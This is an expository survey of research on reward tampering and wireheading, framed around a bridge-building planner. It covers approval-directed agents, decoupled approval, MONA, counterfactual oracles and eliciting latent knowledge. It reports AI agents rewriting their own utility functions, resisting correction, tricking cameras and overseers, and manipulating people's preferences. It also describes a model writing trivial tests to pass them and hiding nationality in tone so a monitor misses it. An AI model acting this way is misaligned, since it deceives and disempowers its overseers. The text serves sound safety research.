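
A planner that uses the present evaluator maximises the expected value of

U₀(s₁) + U₀(s₂) + … + U₀(s₁₀),

where U₀ is the program at the time of planning. If a sound bridge scores 0.9 a year under the original program and an empty riverbank scores 0, three plans compare as follows:

| Plan | Total from future programs | Total from the present program |
|---|---|---|
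| Build a sound bridge | 9 | 9 |
| Build nothing and make the program always return 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Build a sound bridge and make the program always return 1 | 10 | 9 |

Under the first objective, both plans that alter the program score higher than honest work. Under the second, altering the program has no value by itself and adds none to a good bridge. The planner then has no reason to tamper, although nothing forbids it, and if rewriting the program takes even a little effort, honest work is the better plan.

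Abram Demski compares the difference between two planners to the difference between mentioning a word and using it. One planner maximises "the function in the utility module", whatever that function turns out to be, while the other maximises the function that is there now.

According to the 2019 paper by Everitt and colleagues, Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in 2007, when he designed agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He had them judge simulated futures by their current reward function. Dewey's alternative to reward maximisers, the observation-utility maximiser, applies a utility function directly to predicted histories of actions and observations. Demski and Garrabrant write that a reward maximiser works against each safeguard its designers add, but that with an observation-utility agent "the problem vanishes".

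### Why the planner may protect its evaluator

The 2019 paper calls the method current-reward-function optimisation and studies it with causal influence diagrams. For the town's planner, a small diagram has two routes from this year's action to next year's score:

- action → bridge → score
- action → next year's program → score

Using the present evaluator deletes the last arrow of the lower route, because this year's program now supplies next year's score. But a longer route remains:

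- action → next year's program → next year's action → later state of the bridge → score

If someone changes the planner's program, the planner will act differently next year, and that affects the bridge. The planner therefore has a reason to keep its program as it is.

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that this reason is enough to prevent harmful changes. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets it type a command to set its own utility function to 1 for ever. If the agent scores the future with its future utility function, typing the command is optimal, whatever happens on the board. If it uses its present function and foresees how the command would change its later play, it does not type it, because its later self would no longer try to win. Such an agent may still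 modify itself, but only in ways that leave its actual choices optimal under its original utility function.

The same protection works against the designers when they have made a mistake. The 2016 paper warns that the agent will resist correction of a badly written utility function. If the function is supposed to improve through learning, the agent may even modify itself to stop learning.

An agent can avoid this by ignoring the longer route and planning as though its present function will choose all its future actions, even though later functions will actually choose them. The 2016 paper treats this as a defect, since an agent indifferent to changes in itself may damage itself by accident. The 2019 paper presents it as a design option, because such an agent also has no reason to stop people from correcting it.

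Everitt and colleagues illustrate the options with a small grid on which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The function has one number for each kind of object, and the agent can switch either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a tile. Passing the user corrects both numbers. Ideal agents would behave as follows:

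| How the agent scores the future | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Future reward function | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present function, foreseeing the effect of changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Present function, ignoring the effect of changes | Leaves the tiles alone, doesn't avoid the user, and ends up collecting diamonds |

These derivations are about agents that plan perfectly, and the paper leaves practical training methods to later work. They also assume, for example, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. For an agent that foresees the effect of changes, the function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to learn from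 the user's reaction.

### A fixed evaluator that looks at pictures

Keeping the evaluator fixed doesn't help if the planner can deceive it. Suppose U₀ scores predicted photographs of the crossing. A plan to hold a picture of a bridge in front of the camera then scores well, even though U₀ hasn't changed. The 2016 paper notes this limit in its chess example, where the agent won't rewrite its utility function but might still alter the chess program so that it reports a win.

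Hibbard responded by defining utility on the agent's model of the world rather than on its observations. Designers commonly did this for agents with a built-in model, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) extended it to agents that learn their model. If the planner's model correctly represents a riverbank with a photograph in front of it, the evaluator scores the riverbank.

Everitt and colleagues tested this reasoning in a version of the grid where the agent sees only nearby squares and can, in effect, tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. A reward based on what the camera shows favours covering the lens with these pictures and then going to the goal area. A reward based on the agent's beliefs can favour moving the real diamond, because the agent saw where it was before any tampering and could later clear the lens.

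This works only if the evaluator can interpret the beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence that the bridge is sound as (0.9, 0.1), and an updated model might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). An evaluator that still read the first number would reward the opposite of what the town wanted. The observations must also sometimes reveal whether the task succeeded, since otherwise the model need not represent success at all. Demski adds that nobody can supply a perfect model of the world, so an agent might still enter a deceptive situation that its model doesn't represent as deceptive.

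### When the standard lies in a person

In the cases so far, the designers could build their standard into the planner, which is Demski's easy problem of wireheading. His hard problem arises when the standard is in a person's mind. For example, the town may want a bridge that its residents would be glad to have, and nobody can write that standard as a program.

The planner could instead keep several candidate standards, with a probability for each, and learn which one is right. Dewey proposed learning of this kind. But it can bring back the incentive to tamper, as an example shows. Suppose the town wants either a road bridge or a footbridge, with equal probability, and the other kind would be worth nothing to it. The planner can build a good road bridge with probability 0.3 and a good footbridge with probability 0.9. If it asks the residents and does what they say, its expected success is

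½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.9 = 0.6.

It could also run a campaign that persuades everyone to want a footbridge. The campaign's expected success is 0.9 by the wishes the residents would then have, but only ½ × 0.9, or 0.45, by the wishes they had before it. A planner that scores plans by whatever it will later learn about people's wishes therefore prefers the campaign. Demski and Garrabrant give a harsher case, in which an agent makes its job easier by giving people a drug that changes their preferences.

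Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015) studied when agents that are still learning their values have this incentive, and described an "indifferent" agent that avoids it. Another approach is to treat what people say as evidence about a standard that the planner cannot change. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) treats the reward signal as evidence about an unknown true utility function. In the bridge example, a planner that used this approach and understood its own campaign would learn nothing from the residents' enthusiasm for footbridges. Its probabilities would stay at one half each, so the campaign would score 0.45 and asking 0.6.

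On the grid of rocks and diamonds, such an agent goes to the user as soon as possible to learn what to collect. But it needs a rule for how the user's behaviour depends on her real wishes. The agent can't learn this rule from data within the model, because nobody observes the wishes themselves, so the designers have to supply it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual assumption, that people act more or less rationally towards their goals, doesn't hold for answers that the agent has corrupted. With a wrong rule, the planner might treat the residents' enthusiasm after the campaign as evidence of their real wishes, or dismiss a genuine correction. Even with the right rule, it could place too much value on information and interrogate people by force.

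Instead of specifying this rule, the planner could predict what standard people would have set if it had followed some harmless policy, such as going to the user and waiting, and then pursue that standard in the real world. It would have no reason to run the campaign, because the campaign doesn't happen in the imagined history. But it may also ignore a real correction that people would not have made in that history.

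*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal, tries to avoid relying on direct answers. The method would search the planner's world model for the part that represents a particular person, infer her utility function, and give that function to the planner. A candidate function is more probable if it is simple and the person's behaviour serves it unusually well. Suppose two functions are equally simple. If only 1 in 1,000 random ways of acting would serve the first better than the inspector's behaviour does, and 1 in 10 would serve the second better, the first is 100 times as likely.

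The proposal lists serious obstacles. Nobody knows how to identify all the computations inside a neural network's world model, even in principle. The search might pick out a chess program or a thermometer as an agent with simple goals. People may not have utility functions, in which case the method could return a simple function whose best outcomes the person would reject. The researchers had implemented only a toy version with very small sets of functions, policies and environments.

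### A person as the present evaluator

Paul Christiano's approval-directed agents, which he proposed in 2014, work like the present-evaluator designs but with a person in place of the program. The agent estimates how highly a person would rate each possible action if she considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the bribery example, the probability that the inspector will approve once the money arrives is 0.999, but the probability that she would approve now, if someone explained that the plan is to bribe her, is near zero.

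Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains that the overseer's ratings are hypothetical, so one person can oversee many agents and spend her time elsewhere. Christiano also expected such agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer were apathetic and rated actions carelessly, the agent would act half-heartedly but wouldn't aggressively pursue a distorted goal. If she would approve of correcting the agent's design, the agent would help correct it.

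How the overseer rates actions still matters. In Christiano's example, the agent considers driving across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapse, and it assumes the overseer knows whether the bridge will hold. If she always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the agent drives across. Her ratings have to reflect how bad each mistake is. If she rates a needless detour 0.999, a safe crossing 1 and a fatal crossing 0, the detour has the higher expected rating.

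Searching over long plans creates another difficulty. A commenter imagined an exact simulation of the overseer reading a description of every possible sequence of actions. Such a search would find a description that brainwashes her into approving the sequence. Christiano replied that the harm would then come from the description, not from carrying out the sequence. If the search covered only single actions, it could find only single actions that mislead her. He also suggested applying approval inside the agent, so that it takes each step of its own reasoning because she would approve of that step. She would presumably reject a step that looks for errors in her judgement. He added that the overseer should ideally be smarter than the process that generates the proposals.

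Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI systems might learn motives, defended approval-directed agents in March 2026 by comparing them with pride. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex is proud of being honest himself. Alex wants Hugh's approval and could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking he is honest. Hugh would be pleased once the trick had worked. But the Hugh whom Alex imagines while planning acts as a present evaluator and is appalled by the idea, so Alex usually drops it.

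Byrnes argued that some people stay honest even when they are very confident that nobody will ever know, or that those they love will despise them for being honest. A critic suggested that people like Alex may instead fear what happens if the truth comes out. Byrnes's example is good evidence that a capable mind can sometimes work in this way. It doesn't show how reliable the motive is, since people who value honesty also deceive each other. It also doesn't show how to produce the motive in a machine, and Byrnes says he has no plan for building such a system. Another commenter asked what would correct an imagined admirer whose approval had drifted away from what is good. The real Hugh could object only if someone consulted him.

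### A stand-in for the person, and plans she doesn't understand

The real inspector can't judge every plan. Byrnes notes that even a person going about an ordinary day considers several plans a second, so useful amounts of machine work might need billions or trillions of evaluations. The planner would therefore use a learned stand-in for her, and a search over plans can exploit the stand-in's errors just as it exploits errors in a world model.

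As in Turner's diamond example, a planner that aims at the evaluation itself gains by fooling the stand-in, while a planner that aims at real results has a reason to check the stand-in's predictions before acting. But aiming at real results makes the planner no safer against errors in the function that scores them, because that function defines its goal.

Even a perfect copy of the inspector would have her limits. Christiano accepted that the quality of the agent's decisions can't exceed the lower of its own ability and the inspector's. An approval-directed chess player, for example, makes the moves the inspector thinks are good, which may not be the best ones. Byrnes describes an AI working on advanced nanotechnology that considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase he invented to show that a present-day inspector has no way to rate a plan made of concepts she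 has never met. The agent loses most of its value if she rejects everything unfamiliar, but if she approves whatever sounds impressive, the search will favour plans that sound impressive.

Christiano's answer was to improve the overseer and the agent together in small steps, with earlier agents helping her to judge later ones. Byrnes doubts that the training methods proposed for this would produce very capable systems. Demski argues that a person can have good reason to trust an expert's judgement over her own without following the expert's reasoning, as a patient might with an outstanding psychiatrist. The inspector could judge whether the planner's estimates of a bridge's safety are more accurate than hers, and rely on them if they are. She could then approve plans she couldn't assess directly, but she would need evidence of accuracy that the planner hadn't arranged.

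### What was labelled a bridge

Training the stand-in raises a more basic difficulty, because people label its examples. Demski imagines a system that learns what "building a bridge" means. If it learns to recognise bridges from camera pictures, it may accept a video of bridge-building played in front of the lens. The trainers can add examples with a television in front of the camera and label them "not a bridge", but they can't think of every trick in advance.

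It seems better for the system to learn a model of the physical world first, and then a classifier for which states of that model count as bridges. It might then reject even a trick that nobody had listed, and for the right reason: the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. The trainers can also refit the classifier to the same examples whenever the world model changes, so that it keeps its meaning.

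But the people who attach the labels are part of the physical world too, so the labels fit both the hypothesis "this is a bridge" and the hypothesis "this is a situation that people recorded as a training example and labelled a bridge". As in Demski's argument about feedback, the labelling hypothesis can never do worse on the training data, because it predicts whatever label each example was given. If the trainers stage a scene that fools a labeller and mark it "not a bridge", the labelling hypothesis still predicts that label correctly.

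If the labels contain mistakes, the labelling hypothesis fits them better than the intended hypothesis does. Suppose the trainers mislabel 1 example in 100. The intended hypothesis gives each label a 99% chance of being right, while the labelling hypothesis predicts every label, including the wrong ones. After 1,000 examples with 10 mistakes, the evidence favours the labelling hypothesis by a factor of about 2⁸¹. A learner that prefers simple explanations might initially favour the intended hypothesis by a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰, but at this rate about 6,200 examples would cancel that advantage. These figures are illustrative and assume a learner that can represent the labelling process exactly. With perfect labels, the two hypotheses fit equally well, so the learner's initial preference decides between them.

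Judging plans with the present evaluator gives no protection if the planner's standard is "labelled a bridge". A plan to enter false labels in the training records scores well by that standard before anyone has changed anything.

In reply, Demski suggests having people classify imagined cases in which nobody is labelling anything. They might consider a stone arch over a stream in an uninhabited world and call it a bridge. The intended hypothesis also predicts "bridge", but the labelling hypothesis predicts "not a bridge" because that world has no labellers. The example therefore counts against the labelling hypothesis, which no ordinary negative example could do. However, it does not rule out a more elaborate hypothesis, namely "whatever the people outside the imagined world say about it".

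Demski therefore wants people to judge the system's hypotheses as well as its answers, and to tell it that reading "bridge" as "labelled a bridge" is a misunderstanding. People would then need explanations of the learned model that they can understand, which he describes as a large problem in itself. He also wants the system to treat all feedback, including feedback on its hypotheses, as an imperfect guide to what people mean.

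### An agent unsure of its own standard

An agent can have a precisely defined utility function and still be unable to work out the function's value in a given case. Demski gives the example of an AI whose standard is what an imaginary version of human society would decide after deliberating under ideal conditions. The AI can't simulate such a society, so it has to reason about what the society would conclude.

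Suppose the AI works out that the imaginary society would build a detailed simulation of the real world to understand what it was deciding about. That simulation would contain an exact copy of the AI. If the copy could break out and take control of the society, it could make the society adopt values that are very easy to satisfy. Because the original and the copy reason identically, the original's choice determines what the copy does and therefore what the original's own standard is. The AI has then regained influence over the content of its utility function without touching the stored function. Demski offers this as a test of the principle, not as a likely event.

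He proposes that the AI ignore any influence its choices have on its estimate of its own utility function, and plan as though it could affect only the real world. He compares this to causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, not what it merely indicates. The remedy resembles Armstrong's indifferent agent and a proposal to delete from the agent's model, before it plans, every route by which it could manipulate people.

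Deleting those routes from the AI's model causes problems, because the influence still exists in reality. Someone first has to decide which routes count as manipulation. If people would adopt any values the AI suggested, an AI whose model omits that influence would serve a mixture of all the values it might have suggested, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. The AI may also make plans that can't work. Demski imagines two people, Sally and Ben, who hear the same message in the same room and are equally easy to persuade. If the AI's model treats only Sally as immune to persuasion, the AI may rely on her and Ben reacting differently when they will react the same way.

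## Can approval be collected where the plan cannot affect it?

A present evaluator protects the planner's forecasts, but a planner that learns from people also needs real verdicts, which its earlier actions may already have corrupted. Several methods try to prevent any action from affecting the approval used to score it.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, describe the problem as a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, and submits a query q, which is something it wants a person to judge. Her honest answer is δ(s, q). Meanwhile the action changes the state to s′, and the system receives

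C(s′, q, δ(s, q)),

where C is a corruption function. In an undisturbed state, C passes her answer on unchanged. In ordinary training the query is always the action just taken, so an action that corrupts the feedback also collects the corrupted score.

The feedback in this work is approval of an action as a whole, including its long-term consequences. The system therefore learns to prefer whichever action has the highest approval now, without adding up later rewards.

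### Judging a proposal before anyone acts on it

In human-in-the-loop approval, the system describes an action in words, and a person scores the description before the system acts. A plan to pay the inspector is therefore scored before any money arrives. Uesato and colleagues present this mainly to build intuition and call it impractical, since every action has to wait for a person.

As with approval-directed agents, the description can still persuade the overseer, even if the system never tampers with a camera or a database. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a tired overseer may approve a plan quickly because its rationale is fluent. If developers then train on her approvals as evidence of success, the system can learn to write confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This makes careful oversight less likely next time.

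The second proposal also poses a problem, because if the inspector mistakenly approves a payment to herself in the first, she will already have taken the money when she judges the second.

### Judging one action while taking another

Decoupled approval removes the wait. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out one, asks the person about the other, and adjusts the policy using only her answer.

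A two-action example from the paper, applied here to the bridge, shows the difference. Suppose the planner can either build the bridge properly, which deserves an approval of 1, or run a script that adds 10 to every score arriving that day, which deserves 0, and that it currently does each half the time.

| Action | Deserved approval | Score in ordinary training | Average score in decoupled training |
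|---|---|---|---|
| Build properly | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Run the script | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, only running the script adds the extra 10. In decoupled training, the script runs on half the days whichever action the planner queries, so both averages rise by 5 and building stays ahead by 1. If the planner ran the script 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 for building and 9 for the script.

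The general result assumes that tampering adds some amount m(s′) to the score, and that this amount doesn't depend on the query. Policy-gradient training moves the policy, on average, in the direction

E[(δ(s, q) + m) · ∇log π(q | s)] = E[δ(s, q) · ∇log π(q | s)] + E[m] · E[∇log π(q | s)],

where ∇log π(q | s) is the change that makes q more likely. The right-hand side splits in this way because the system draws q independently of the action that determines m. The last factor is zero, since probabilities add up to one and any push towards some actions is a push away from others. The average update is therefore exactly what it would be if nobody could tamper.

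Independence within each step isn't enough for every algorithm. Uesato and colleagues also studied Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the policy favours tampering, the system tampers more and also asks about tampering more, so over the course of training those questions tend to coincide with inflated scores. Giving larger updates to queries that the current policy rarely makes corrects for this. With the correction, the two-action learner preferred the honest action more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. Without it, the learner did so in 15% of runs, and with ordinary approval training it did so in none. Uesato and colleagues proved that the corrected version's estimated differences between actions converge to the true differences in approval.

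They then tested larger agents in a simulated 3D world, where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push or throw. A separately trained network served as the overseer and did not specifically penalize tampering.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
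| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that no block can alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is roughly the rate of accidental tampering, and the better of the decoupled agents matched it. But switching to approval that the agent maximised one step at a time had already produced most of the drop from 78%. Agents trained this way tampered when the blocks lay on their route to the apples, but didn't seek the blocks out. On a second task, with an overseer that did penalise tampering, every approval-trained agent tampered in at most 3% of episodes, whether decoupled or not.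 The results are averages of two training runs.

The experiments needed about 100 million steps, more than any human overseer could rate. A person would also find the decoupled questions harder, because she would have to judge actions whose results she would never see. The proofs and the main experiments assume that she judges these actions accurately.

### Corruption that favours itself

The assumption that tampering raises all scores equally is a strong one, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. An inspector who has taken a bribe becomes more lenient about bribes, or about the contractor who paid, but not about everything.

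Suppose running the script adds 10 only to scores for running the script. If the planner runs it a fraction p of the time, the average decoupled scores are 1 for building and 10p for the script, so training favours the script once p exceeds 10%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that decoupling may still work if the system rarely picks such actions, as it does here when p is below 10%.

Lasting effects lower the threshold. If one use of the script distorts the next 11 judgements, a planner that uses it only 1% of the time keeps the distortion in force for 1 − 0.99¹¹, or about 10.5%, of them, which is already enough. A permanent change in the inspector's taste needs to happen only once. By contrast, a permanent bonus on every score would leave the average update unchanged, however large the bonus was. For decoupled approval, whether corruption lasts therefore matters less than whether it affects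 some scores more than others.

### Training each step on a forecast

A forgery usually takes several steps. The planner might obtain the camera password on Monday and swap the picture on Friday. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes credit for Friday's approval back to Monday's action, so the planner learns to get the password even if nobody understands why it does so.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to stop this flow of credit. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

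r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The actual later rewards play no part. An inspector who sees no reason for a bridge-building system to want a camera password gives Monday's action a low forecast. She doesn't have to guess what Friday's action would have been.

Farquhar and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state and rewards, while an ordinary agent also has an incentive to control all later states and rewards. The current rewards include the forecast of an action's usefulness, so a MONA agent can still gain by making an action sound more useful than it is.

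The MONA paper compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks, using the same rewards for both. In the first, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then writing code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a real sort. It scored lower on its own tests but higher on hidden ones.

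The second task was to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat that by describing the same finances in a gloomier tone for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and a monitor for mentions of nationality rarely flagged its summaries. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the stated nationality made no difference to its decisions. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its tone, so the monitor doesn't seem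 to have caused the hiding.

The third task, Camera Dropbox, is close to the bridge example. On a small grid, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first pushes a box in front of the camera can score with both. In Farquhar and colleagues' released results for neural-network agents, ordinary training produced agents that exploited the blocked camera in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%. MONA also worked on an agent that began by blocking the camera every time, so its success can't be explained only by agents failing to discover the trick.

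A fourth test, with agents bidding in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to produce collusion across auctions, but the agents never colluded consistently, so the test could not show whether MONA would prevent it.

### Whose forecast?

MONA's protection depends on where the forecast comes from. The safest approach is for the overseer to ask whether an action would help her finish the task herself. She can approve more actions if she instead predicts how useful each would be to the agent, without watching what the agent does next. She could also use a prediction market, but the traders might notice a hidden signal in a loan summary and predict a high score without saying why. The least safe approach is to wait for the real outcome and base her approval on that, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

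A little dependence on outcomes is enough to bring the problem back. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried scoring each summary by how well a fixed copy of the model decided when given it. The agent being trained soon learned to convey nationality through tone again, because the copy responded to it.

An overseer who relies only on foresight limits what the system can learn. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players thought it was a blunder, and MONA would have struggled to teach it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that if the forecasts correctly value what an expert would do next, MONA does at least as well as the expert, measured by the reward it is given. That is better than imitation, but only one step of improvement on the expert's own way of working.

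Some hacks need only one step. The programming model could have written code that recognised each test and printed the expected answer. MONA doesn't prevent such hacks, so designers have to make the steps small enough for someone to judge. It also doesn't rule out longer hacks. An agent may take the first half of one because it looks useful for some other reason, and a model may hack without being rewarded for it because of aims it acquired elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

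The forecasts for Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, which a real overseer would not have. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced them with forecasts from small trained classifiers. His paper also reports the 91.5% and 0% figures, but he took them from the released data and did not retrain those agents. The best run with a learned overseer had no hacking, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had a single run. One of his two classifiers also learned to predict hacking, whereas MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise it. The experiment leaves open whether a realistic overseer can be good enough to teach the task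 and still be safe.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

An approval can also be independent of an action because the action never reached anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to oracles, which are AI systems that can only answer questions. An ordinary oracle that optimizes for a high score might write an answer that persuades its readers to release it, or a prediction that comes true because people read it.

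A counterfactual oracle earns a score only when an "erasure" occurs. With some small probability, a machine hides the answer from everybody, waits for the event in question, and scores the prediction automatically. In all other cases people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. If F is the quantity it has to predict and o is its answer, the reward can be

−(F − o)² if an erasure occurs, and 0 otherwise.

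The oracle does best by giving the average value F would have if nobody read the answer. Persuasive wording doesn't raise its score, because the score counts only when nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts nobody reads. For a company that would earn 6 with no forecast, it predicts 6, and the company earns 7.8 once that forecast is published. An oracle scored on published forecasts could predict 10.5, which would be exactly right because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but stayed well above zero on published ones. Its users have to work out for themselves how the world will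 react to its answer.

The questions also have to be ones that a machine can check without anyone reading the oracle's answer. Asking whether a medical treatment works is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. The method suits predictions better than bridge designs, because a builder normally has to read a design before anyone can test it. It also requires that users not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will, it may predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The method also fails if the oracle can manipulate the scoring machine.

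*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two linked copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The score comes only from the second. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), the erasures happen only in the world the system uses for planning. This avoids discarding real answers, but makes the design depend more on the accuracy of the system's model.

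Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits persuasion by letting the oracle choose only from a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, such as "yes" and "no". The oracle must receive its score for each answer before the next question, or a series of harmless answers could add up to a harmful message.

### Ignoring influence along chosen routes

Many of these methods follow a general pattern that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) describe in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by manipulating it, as with people's political beliefs. A path-specific objective scores an action by its effects, except those that pass through the delicate part. To exclude these, the score is calculated as if the delicate part were in the state it would have reached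 under some default action. They interpret both decoupled approval and the present-evaluator method as path-specific objectives.

In their example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 and the short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent whose objective holds his position fixed gains nothing by pushing, so it takes the long path. But if he falls in by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, a planner with the same kind of objective wouldn't bribe the inspector, but it might still build the cheap bridge if it found that someone else had already bribed her.

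The bridge example shows why the choice of route matters. Holding the inspector's belief fixed would remove the motive to deceive her, but her approval would then no longer depend on the bridge either, since news of the bridge reaches the record only through her. The designers would have to cut individual arrows instead. If ā is a default plan that sends no messages, pays nobody and leaves the camera alone, the chance of a verdict v becomes

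Σ P(b | a) · P(c | ā) · P(i | b, c, ā) · P(j | i, ā) · P(k | j, ā) · P(v | k, ā).

The real plan a now appears only in the first factor, which is the simple formula the town originally had in mind. But to write it, the town needs a world model that represents the six links separately and a complete list of the ways a plan can affect each one. Paint that hides a crack still raises the score, because it acts through the bridge itself.

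Measurement is also difficult. When effects unfold over several steps, experiments alone can't in general separate the part that travels along one route from the rest, so the designers need a simulator or further assumptions.

A system with no incentive to change users' preferences can still change them. The 2022 paper tests a simulated news service whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Treating their preferences as delicate slowed the drift in those preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The approach is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm, and the paper offers no way to prove that in advance.

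### Learning a standard that the planner cannot influence

A planner that is still learning what people want can also try to influence what it learns, like the planner that campaigns for a footbridge because footbridges are easier to build. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process "riggable" if the agent's behaviour can change, on average, which standard the agent learns.

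Their example is a child who will adopt whatever career the first parent asked recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child learns nothing by asking and is choosing the answer by choosing the parent. If asking the mother also loses the child 1 point whatever the career, the child still asks her, because that yields 9 points instead of 1. Yet by either career's own standard, asking the father would have been better.

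Making the average outcome independent of the agent's behaviour is not enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the goal. Whether or not it does, its goal is equally likely to end up as "white wins" or "black wins", so the process is unriggable. But the agent still reverses the goal, because losing is much easier than winning.

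The stronger condition is that the process be uninfluenceable, meaning that the right standard must depend only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not influence. If the child knows that both parents would give the same answer, asking either one only reveals that answer.

One remedy for the footbridge campaign was to pursue the standard people would have set under some harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues show that this makes any learning process uninfluenceable.

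They compared this method with ordinary learning on a small grid where the agent could visit either parent, collect money or collect a stethoscope. In one version, both parents would have said "doctor". The ordinary agent gave each career equal weight until it asked, so it never asked and went straight for the money. It scored 4.9 points under that equal weighting, but −0.1 under the reward for becoming a doctor. The counterfactual agent, which was scored by what the mother would have said, collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

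The drawback is that people must settle a great deal beforehand. They must define "asking" and "parent" in a way that the agent can apply to a world where the conversation never took place. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If a town keeps the power to change the planner's standard halfway through a project, it therefore also gives the planner a possible reason to influence that change.

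## Can a real success be told from a corrupted signal?

The methods so far either prevent a plan from influencing its verdict or score the plan by a standard it cannot change. Another approach lets the planner produce corrupt plans and tries to catch them before anyone carries them out. A planner that correctly predicts approval after a bribe has probably also predicted the payment. If people could read that part of the prediction, they could reject the plan before the bribe is paid.

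Telling a real success from a corrupted signal is easier in the bridge example than in a neural network, because the example's world model has separate variables for the bridge (b), the inspector's belief (j) and the record (v). A neural network's intermediate results, called activations, are long lists of numbers, and nobody has labelled which of them describe the bridge.

### The diamond in the vault

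ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, introduced the problem with an imagined vault. An AI system protects a diamond by operating machinery that the owners can't follow in detail. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose forecast shows the diamond in place. In one such sequence, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. The predictor forecasts the picture correctly, and its activations may also represent the theft. Information that is in the predictor but not in the forecast video is called latent knowledge. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting a truthful report of it.

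An obvious method is to train a second network, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" from the predictor's activations. People supply the answers for sequences they understand, and hope that the reporter's answers will stay truthful on sequences they don't. But two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One, a direct translator, finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and answers from that, while the other, a human simulator, predicts what a person looking at the evidence would believe and gives that as its answer.

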